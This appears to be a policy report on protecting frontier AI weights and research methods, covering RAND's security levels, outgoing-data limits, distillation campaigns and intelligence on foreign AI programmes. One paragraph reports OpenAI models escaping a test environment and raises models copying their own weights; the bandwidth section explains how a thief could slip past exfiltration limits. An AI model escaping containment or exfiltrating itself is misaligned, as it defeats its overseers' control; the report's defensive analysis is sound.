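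- **Buildings.** The secure areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding against radio emissions. Racks that hold the most sensitive machines must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. Builders need to know this before they pour the concrete.
- **Chips.** Designers have to include security features before manufacturing starts. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, whereas the draft wants the AI chip to control this itself. Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against.
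- **Staff.** Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter a secure area unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. A company has to interview these people and their references, and check them again every 13 months.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. If the growth rate METR has measured continues, the time horizon of the best models would grow about a hundredfold by the end of 2028, and would triple during the six-month activation period alone. The draft is mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's web page at the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the present path such automation is likely to happen before anyone reaches SL5. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet its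 threshold for dramatic acceleration, which makes the warning more credible.

An AI model could also try to copy its own weights out. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, though there is no sign that they took their weights. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider. Many defences against spies would also hinder it, but the first version contains no measures specifically for this threat.

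### How a limit on outgoing data works

If a model has N parameters, each takes b bytes to store, and data can leave at r bits per second, then copying the model out takes

T = 8Nb / r

seconds, since there are eight bits in a byte. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, they would leave in about 4.4 hours. A thief could start after the staff had gone home and finish before they came back. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take about 18 days.

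| Outgoing limit | Two bytes per parameter (2 terabytes) | Half a byte per parameter (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The last column accounts for the fact that a thief could compress the weights first. People who run open models on small computers often store each parameter in half a byte and lose relatively little performance. A company that based its limit on the full-size file would have only a quarter of the time it expected.

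The table assumes, however, that the thief can use the whole connection. The company's own traffic takes up part of it, and a sudden increase in traffic might set off an alarm. A thief who used only a tenth of a 10-megabit connection to avoid attention would need half a year to take the full-size file. By then, on METR's trend, the developer's newest model would have about three times the time horizon of the stolen one. If the company retrained the model during the theft, the thief could end up with pieces of different versions.

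The limit also restricts legitimate use. At roughly 4.5 bytes of text per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 280,000 tokens a second, enough for about 9,000 copies of a model each writing 30 tokens a second. A company using a model only for its own research could work within that limit, especially if it kept the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sent out only the results, as the draft suggests, but a public service with millions of customers could not. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

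A limit on outbound bandwidth works only if the model is much larger than its normal output, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Under a limit of 10 megabits per second, an attacker could copy a model with 20 billion parameters, at two bytes each, in about nine hours. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, taking a checkpoint from a less secure server, or sabotaging the model instead of copying it. Protecting research methods, which may fit into a few lines of code, requires different defences, as does preventing a rival from training its own model on answers that customers receive legitimately.

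Even when the limit works as intended, it mostly delays theft. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Eighteen days are useful only if the company is watching for unusual traffic and someone on duty has the authority to cut the connection, even if that stops expensive work.

### Where developers stand

Outsiders have little firm information about how well developers protect their weights. In May 2025 Thiergart said that no one had publicly stated the labs' security levels, and informally estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. The estimate is now 18 months old, and companies may have made considerable progress since.

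Anthropic has described its aims more specifically than most. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections against theft by non-state attackers, including limits on data leaving the systems that hold weights. These protections are close to SL3, but SL3 is meant to cover insiders, and Anthropic excluded sophisticated ones. It also did not claim it could stop a state that targeted it specifically.

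Nevo reviewed the security commitments in other companies' 2025 policies. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. That would protect such a model from opportunistic hackers but not from a criminal syndicate. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company may do more than its policy requires.

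Sources agree more about the highest level, SL5. RAND, Nevo and the task force all concluded that nobody had reached it. Their findings are not independent, since Nevo led RAND's study and the task force adopted RAND's levels. All three also want companies to invest more in security. But the SL5 draft, which the developers' own security staff helped with, also treats SL5 as something for 2028 or later.

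The Foundation for American Innovation found that operators either treat AI facilities like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, with no consistent way of checking the results. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 and mean different things. Work to fix this is under way, and the agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for data-centre security from CAISI, the US testing body. An agreed SL3 standard would probably be the most useful of these in the near term, because officials could use it to check whether companies meet a level they could plausibly reach now.

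The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and supply chains to separate work, so it is not yet a complete guide to building a secure site. The final version would also be voluntary for private companies.

### What only the state can supply

Companies can buy better locks and hire former spies, but they can't get certain kinds of help without the government.

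A company sees attacks on its own network, while an intelligence agency may see a foreign service choosing its targets. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that relies on published cases will underestimate the threat. Nevo recommends giving developers regular and emergency threat intelligence reports, and speeding up security clearances so that key employees can read them.

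**Vetting.** An employer can check criminal records and contact references, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign service. The SL5 draft asks staff to fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for clearances, but says this may not be enough. Ordinary clearances would be a poor substitute because, according to Thiergart, they take too long for the industry and developers depend on many technical employees who are not US citizens. Nevo points to nuclear power, where federal rules already provide for screening people who work at private plants.

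The difficulty of vetting staff depends on how many people need access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorised access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. The government could manage special checks on 30 people at each company, but not on 3,000. Tools that let researchers use a model without being able to copy it would therefore also make vetting easier.

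The draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for highly classified material. But it allows a company's own security chief to certify the building, and lists as an open question whether this gives real assurance. A government inspector would be more independent and would have seen how such rooms fail. The government can also give contractors access to NSA-certified encryption devices that other companies cannot get.

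US agencies have developed ways to make hardware resist tampering but have not always shared them. They could release some of these to chip makers and fund research with no quick commercial return. Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials. Commercial testing firms could not fully reproduce such attacks.

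Section 6601 of the defence law of December 2025 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance for protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Companies don't have to follow this guidance. Section 1513 of the same law orders security standards that will become requirements in relevant Pentagon contracts. However, that section addresses risks to the Pentagon from the AI it uses, so a developer's most advanced internal model could fall outside it.

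President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence agencies offers companies direct help. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
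- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The help offered in the memorandum is close to what companies cannot get elsewhere, so the policy is aimed at the right problem. But a company with weak security can decline any of it. The deadline passed on 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish what they have agreed or which companies have joined, so the public cannot use it to check whether the help has arrived.

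Responsibility is also unclear. Four senior officials share the task, and their agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the American Security Project, a think tank, found that no federal agency is in charge of the national response when someone targets data centres. A company that discovered a theft would have to guess whether to call the FBI, the NSA or CISA.

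### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. Smaller pilot sites would come first. They could run finished models but not train large ones from scratch. Officials could move a model to one of these sites if tests after training showed that it was too dangerous to leave where it was.

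Companies are unlikely to pay for all of this security themselves. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it against a third country, or plants a hidden flaw in one for use in wartime, the developer bears only a small part of the damage. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. Both are good reasons for public funding or requirements that apply to all developers, but neither determines how much security is enough.

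Slower research could be a bigger drawback of strict security than the expense of the buildings. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, theft would wipe out this lead, and strict security slows its research by 10 per cent. Over a year, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress. The security would still protect the lead on balance if it cut that year's chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, because a fifth of six months is 1.2 months. If research slowed by 30 per cent, the chance would have to fall by more than 60 points.

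The numbers are invented, and counting only the lead leaves out harms such as terrorists obtaining a stolen model, which would favour more security. But they illustrate why the way a company applies security matters as much as the amount it spends. Keeping weights off laptops hinders researchers very little, while banning interactive work near the weights hinders them a lot and makes sense only for models whose theft would be very serious.

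Nevo and the task force propose preparing for the strictest security rules now but applying them only when a model is dangerous enough to need them. Companies and the government would build the sites, order the chips and design the procedures in advance, which would avoid most of the slowdown until the rules took effect. The plan depends on someone noticing in time that a model has become that dangerous. Staff would also need to learn to work in an enclave before an emergency, so at least one team at each company should practise.

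The strictest protection, SL5, was also hard to justify for the models of 2024. A state could have trained its own GPT-4 for much less than the $1 billion attack budget in the SL5 draft, if it had the chips and the know-how. One extra theft may cost an agency far less than the full budget, because it can reuse many of its tools and contacts. Even so, SL5 is for models that are worth far more than they cost to train, such as one that could take over most AI research. SL3 is easier to justify for every frontier model, because the attackers it stops are far more common and its measures are cheaper.

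One objection is that theft matters less as Chinese developers catch up and publish their own weights. A stolen model also goes out of date quickly, although one that can improve its successors might let a thief keep pace. Thiergart replies that sabotage becomes more tempting when the race is close, since a rival could gain a lead by secretly damaging a training run. Isolated networks and vetted staff help against both theft and sabotage, but a limit on outgoing data helps only against theft.

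### The objection that no defence can stop a determined state

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Past attacks offer some support for this view. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, and have sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant even though its control systems were not connected to the internet. At the other extreme, some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. The public record cannot settle this disagreement because the most successful operations may still be secret.

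The usual way to protect model weights is with several layers of defence. If each layer stopped an attacker half the time, and the layers were independent, one attempt in four would get through the two layers of SL3, one in 16 through the four of SL4, and one in 256 through the eight of SL5. Real layers are never fully independent, so one in 256 is far too optimistic as a forecast. One corrupt administrator may be able to switch off several layers, and a flaw in one supplier's product may affect them all. The SL5 draft therefore requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites.

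Even the strongest states have limited resources, which also weakens the objection. If a company's defences are poor, a foreign service can steal its weights in one of the hundred or more routine operations it runs each year. If the company has reached SL4, the service may have to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up another target. Good defences may also delay the thieves long enough for someone to notice them. SL3 and SL4 would still keep out the criminals, terrorists and less capable states they are meant to stop.

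The sceptics are more convincing when they warn against relying on secrecy. However well a developer guards a model, its government should not assume that other countries will take years to get it. Banks, utilities and armed forces need to be able to cope if an enemy has the same model, and officials need to hear about a theft within hours so that they can warn these organisations.

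## Protecting research methods and preventing copying through outputs

A rival can catch up with a developer without stealing its model weights. It can learn the method used to produce them, hire someone who knows that method, or buy access to the finished model and train its own on the outputs. The isolated networks and data limits that protect weights would not stop a researcher from describing an idea in conversation.

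### Why know-how is hard to contain

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to this kind of knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to clean training data, a method for improving a model after its main training, or a way to run it on fewer chips.

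Better methods can substitute for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that stole two years' worth of a competitor's methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model to use immediately, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But applying it takes chips, data and engineers, so a criminal gang could do little with a stolen method except sell it.

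The same method may exist in code, a design document, a chat thread, a slide for management and several people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A transfer limit of 1 megabit per second would delay the theft of a large model by months, but a two-page description could be sent in about a twentieth of a second.

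RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of which also apply to model weights. The six that apply only to insights include recruiting former employees, drawing secrets out of people in friendly conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts RAND consulted worried most about spies who work through people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former staff. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may also reveal one team's secret method to an employee on another team.

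### RAND's five insight security levels

The five insight security levels (ISLs) correspond to the same classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each ISL starts with the weight protections of the matching SL and adds measures to protect know-how. The most important of these measures is compartmentalization, dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical additions |
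|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Threat-detection software on important devices, private AI instances for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with code words, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
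| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Staff confined to one top compartment, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

RAND illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how well her company's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data, but another team owns the recipe.

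At ISL2, Chen asks her manager for the recipe. Her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary instead. No software enforces this process, so it depends on people's good judgment. A hacker who takes over Chen's account gets her team's files and the summary. At ISL1, the hacker could open the recipe itself, because every employee has access to it.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office whose staff may not see technical content. Two researchers in a shielded building write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then take it on a removable drive to a handover point, and someone wipes the drive afterwards. A foreign service that recruits Chen learns only what people in her compartment know. But if the summary leaves out something she needs, she has to start again.

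ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice, and many developers may already meet them. RAND considers ISL3 achievable for a company that works like a defence contractor, while ISL4 and ISL5 may require government help. RAND did not measure how much any level would slow research. Only one of the 20 experts it consulted had AI research listed as a specialism, so the framework is a better guide to how secrets leak than to how much security researchers could tolerate.

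### What distillation can transfer

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many prompts that target a particular ability, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The company can also use the stronger model to generate practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

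The technique can work with fairly little data. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

But distillation doesn't reveal the original model's weights, its training code or the method that produced it. Researchers have recovered a small part of the weights of some OpenAI models by querying them, but experts disagree about how much more such attacks could recover. The copying company still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it. It also can't query a model that the developer keeps for internal use. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a rival would have to steal internal models to reach the frontier, because waiting for each public release would leave it months behind.

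It is less clear how completely a distilled model acquires the original's abilities. In an April memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned of foreign models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A model can score well on familiar tests and still do worse on unfamiliar work, so officials who want to know what a rival has gained need new tests that neither model was trained on.

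Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic told two senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

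Anthropic said it had traced the first three campaigns through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusations fairly credible. However, Anthropic published counts and descriptions without the logs outsiders would need to check them, and it has a commercial interest in the matter.

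In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The agencies went further and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. That could be true of the later stages of training, where a small amount of good data has a large effect. It can't be true of the bulk of the training data, because even ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek said it used to train V3.

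Some of the advisory's details are also odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those two models until later. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of any particular model.

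China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the allegation of fake accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. DeepSeek told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web data used to train R1's base model would have included some AI-generated text.

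The US government has had limited means of punishing distillation. In June, export controls did not cover it (Osmonbekov, 2026). That month, Stan (2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek but the administration had delayed them to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Defences against distillation

Usage limits on each account would not be enough to prevent copying. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the average account made about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy customer might make. Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

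Many of the people behind these accounts use proxy services, which resell access to American models and replace accounts as developers ban them. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic has responded by using software to detect suspicious patterns, tightening checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most, and sharing information with other developers, cloud companies and authorities.

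NSA, CISA and FBI recommend all of these approaches except the stricter account checks. They also advise developers to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. This is riskier than blocking an account or hiding the model's detailed reasoning from everyone, because honest customers wouldn't know their answers had been altered. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand honest customers, a service with ten million customers would give worse answers to 10,000 of them, some of whom might be using the model for medical or security work. Chinese companies also check the quality of the answers they collect, so they may notice the changes.

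When one developer blocks a company from distilling its models, that company can switch to another developer's. Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Reuters, as cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can also distil a model by buying records of other people's conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying because the original customer may have been legitimate.

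### Secrecy or openness

Secrecy hampers a research company because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that confining people to one compartment is particularly challenging in AI. Vetting at ISL5 could also exclude many foreign researchers. In separate work on security rules, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. Secrecy may also reduce safety, because colleagues who cannot see how a model was trained are less able to spot a dangerous mistake.

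Openness also has drawbacks. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and developers everywhere have since built on it, including Google's competitors in China. Nobody can withdraw a method after publishing it. Techniques for improving a finished model deserve particular care because they are often cheap, so a small group could use them to strengthen a model whose weights are public. Releasing weights also lets a rival collect a model's outputs without creating fake accounts.

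RAND takes no position on which insights companies should share. A blanket policy of secrecy or openness seems hard to defend. Secrecy makes most sense for a training method that saves a lot of computing and cannot be inferred from the product. It makes less sense for an idea that competitors can work out by using the model, or for a safety technique that the developer wants rivals to adopt.

Rivals may also find the same method on their own. Suppose each competing lab has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any month. A single competitor would take 20 months on average to find it. With five working independently, the first would find it after a little over four months on average. The method could still stay secret if that lab kept quiet, but not if it published.

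Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how hard it is to tell rediscovery from copying. OpenAI released its first in September 2024 and hid the detailed reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its method. If DeepSeek worked out the method itself, OpenAI's secrecy delayed it very little. If distillation was essential, as the US agencies imply, better defences might have delayed DeepSeek for longer.

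### Evidence that secrecy is buying time

The best recent evidence comes from Z.AI, which planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New US restrictions on overseas computing could push the launch into 2027, but they took effect only on 19 November, so they probably don't explain why the model was already late. This is one unnamed source's account of one delay, and AI projects often run late for ordinary reasons. Three days before the report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones because of a new design. If so, losing access to the outputs of American models may have encouraged the company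 to find better methods of its own.

A more convincing test would compare rivals' progress in protected and unprotected skills. If a developer blocked attempts to copy its model's coding skills but not its translation skills, and rivals then fell behind only in coding, the defences would be the likely reason. A general slowdown would suggest a shortage of chips or money instead. Developers could also put harmless, distinctive patterns in some answers and check whether those patterns appear in rivals' models.

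Officials could assess how well secrecy protects research methods by measuring how long rivals take to adopt a technique after its inventor first uses it. They could compare this delay for secret and published techniques of similar difficulty, then weigh any months gained against the research time lost to compartmentalizing information and vetting staff. Companies would have to share the dates in confidence, because rivals could use a public list of secret methods to guide their own research.

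## Intelligence priorities: watching foreign AI programmes

Nobody can tell how much time secrecy gains without knowing how far foreign rivals have got. Intelligence services have to find this out, and AI is harder to watch than nuclear weapons were, when Cold War analysts could count missiles. In RAND's collection of papers on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI progress lies mostly in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders struggle to assess.

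### What a service would need to know

| Question | Possible sources | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips and data centres? | Satellite images, trade records, suppliers | Companies smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| How much power do they use? | Grid data, heat images, orders for transformers | Ordinary cloud services use power too |
| Who works there? | Papers, job adverts, travel records | Researchers go quiet for commercial reasons |
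| Which methods do they use? | Published code, informants, intercepted messages | Published methods may be old, and leaks may be bait |
| What can unreleased models do? | Informants, hacked networks, leaked test scores | Staff may exaggerate, or train models for the test |
| Do the armed forces use them? | Contracts, exercises, captured equipment | A signed contract may never produce a working system |
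| What do leaders intend? | Speeches, budgets, intercepted messages | Leaders bluff and change their minds |

Tracking chips is a good way to start monitoring foreign AI programmes because large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and a single frontier model could need millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Until recently, there were also fairly few large foreign sites to watch. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), though China is now trying to close the gap.

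A site's power use gives a rough check on its computing capacity. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 chips. With older chips that do half as much work per watt, the same power would support half the computing. National electricity totals are a much worse guide. China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, according to SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo from an American policy group, but most of it went to factories, homes and other uses unrelated to AI.

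Even a careful count of chips can miss a lot. China has obtained advanced chips through smuggling, according to CNAS (2025), another think tank. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for RAND's collection, adds that one country may operate a data centre in another, and that the number of chips does not measure how well their owner uses them. If better methods still halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, an analyst whose knowledge of a rival's methods is 16 months old could underestimate what its chips can do by a factor of four.

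ARI's *The Weakest Link* argues that AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input, and looks at energy, data and talent as well as chips. This suggests watching whichever input is scarcest. Anthropic says Chinese labs have world-class talent but that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it is not neutral. If it is right, though, a sudden increase in their chip supply would matter more than another thousand graduates.

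A drop in published research can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British work on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb, and he was right. The same inference would be much weaker for AI today, because companies also stop publishing to protect their products. SCSP warned in January 2025 that American publication counts could fall as large companies became more secretive. A foreign analyst could mistake that for a decline in research or for a military project.

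A released model shows the least that its developer can do. The company may have been using a better one internally for months.

Military use of AI may be the hardest thing for outsiders to detect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two more of RAND's contributors, explain that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, which lets a government pass off military AI as civilian. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn industrial secrets and military weaknesses, so states are unlikely to let them in. Changes in how an army trains or buys equipment would be better evidence, but they come later.

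American experts disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI. SCSP named two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build it and concluded that China was better organised for the contest. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is more cautious, finding a "messy and still-developing mix" of aims in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. The cautious reading seems better supported, since an institute can announce an ambition without having the chips to pursue it.

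Karl Mueller suggests in the RAND collection that China's leaders could also let American companies reach AGI first, steal the results and concentrate on using them better. An intelligence service that looked only for a giant training run would miss this strategy. More spying on American labs would be a better sign of it.

CNAS recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. It warns that AGI's arrival may not be a distinct or observable event. A president who asks only whether China has AGI may therefore never get a clear answer, but analysts could report on particular abilities.

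### The collection order in NSPM-11

The White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, orders the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of intelligence on foreign AI that threatens national security, economic security or American competitiveness (Section 4(e)). The order covers everything from chips and data to finished applications, as well as foreign governments' AI policies. The Secretary of State must write a strategy for working with allies on these threats and sharing findings with them.

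An order this broad does little to help collectors decide what to look at first, or which other targets should get fewer satellites and linguists. It also has no deadline, although most of the tasks around it are due within 90 or 120 days. A classified annex, due by 3 September, may be more specific.

The memorandum requires no public report on this work, so outsiders can't tell how much agencies have done. The September advisory on distillation shows that agencies are studying Chinese developers closely enough to accuse six by name, but its muddled dates raise some doubt about the quality of the analysis.

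In October President Trump also chose the director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the role includes leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that the task force is concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

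Having one person in both jobs could help, because Clayton can compare foreign programmes with American ones and take a warning straight to the White House. But the domestic job could easily crowd out the foreign one. Companies may also be less frank with an intelligence chief who is looking for laws to use against them.

### When the facts are inside American companies

An analyst can't judge whether a foreign programme is ahead without knowing what unreleased American models can do. American companies also hold evidence about their rivals, such as the account records that Anthropic used to trace distillation. This information is legally awkward for foreign-intelligence agencies to get.

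Under the National Security Act of 1947, the CIA has no police or subpoena powers and no internal-security role. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, limits what agencies may collect about "US persons", which include companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. Agencies generally need a court order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to monitor an American company's communications inside the country. The order requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a developer doesn't meet that standard just because foreign spies want its secrets.

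Suppose the NSA learns that a Chinese lab is using a training method very similar to one that an American company has kept secret. To tell whether the method was stolen or developed independently, the NSA needs to know when the American company invented it and who had access to it. It can ask the company, but the company may refuse to answer. The FBI can investigate if there is reason to suspect espionage, and can use subpoenas and search warrants that the CIA cannot. But an investigation takes time, and the similarity alone may not be enough to justify a warrant.

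NSPM-11 relies mainly on the consent of AI companies. Government Executive (2026) reported that it calls on agencies including the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with them. The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which the law already forbade. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

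The legal limits have a good purpose. AI companies hold the private conversations of a very large number of Americans, and an agency seeking a model's test scores could be tempted to look at those conversations too. The civilian officials who test domestic models could reduce this risk by giving analysts only the results they need for a comparison, though this would leave out any company that had not agreed to testing.

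### How to combine ambiguous signs

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a secret crash programme, a state-run effort to build AGI as fast as possible. They then notice that the rival's best researchers have stopped publishing, which they believe would happen 60 per cent of the time with a crash programme and 10 per cent of the time without one. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating the officials' estimate.

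In 1,000 such situations, a programme would exist in 100, and researchers would go quiet in 60 of those. They would also go quiet in 90 of the 900 situations without a programme. So a programme would exist in 60 of the 150 cases with the sign, or 40 per cent. The sign quadruples the probability of a programme, but it is still more likely to be a false alarm.

Next, officials spot a large chip order with no named customer. If this sign has the same reliability and is independent of the first, it will appear in 36 of the 60 cases with a programme and 9 of the 90 without. The probability rises to 36 out of 45, or 80 per cent. In general,

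odds after = odds before × P(sign if programme) / P(sign if no programme)

The fraction here is 6, so each independent sign multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9 and then to 36:9.

The second step fails if the signs share a cause. An ordinary company preparing a commercial product might tell its researchers to stop publishing and order a lot of chips in the same month. Suppose that, after researchers stop publishing, a large chip order follows in 80 per cent of cases with a crash programme and 50 per cent of cases without one. That leaves 48 real cases and 45 false ones, so the probability of a crash programme is 52 per cent instead of 80, even though each sign can be as reliable on its own as before. If both reports come from the same informant, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 40 per cent.

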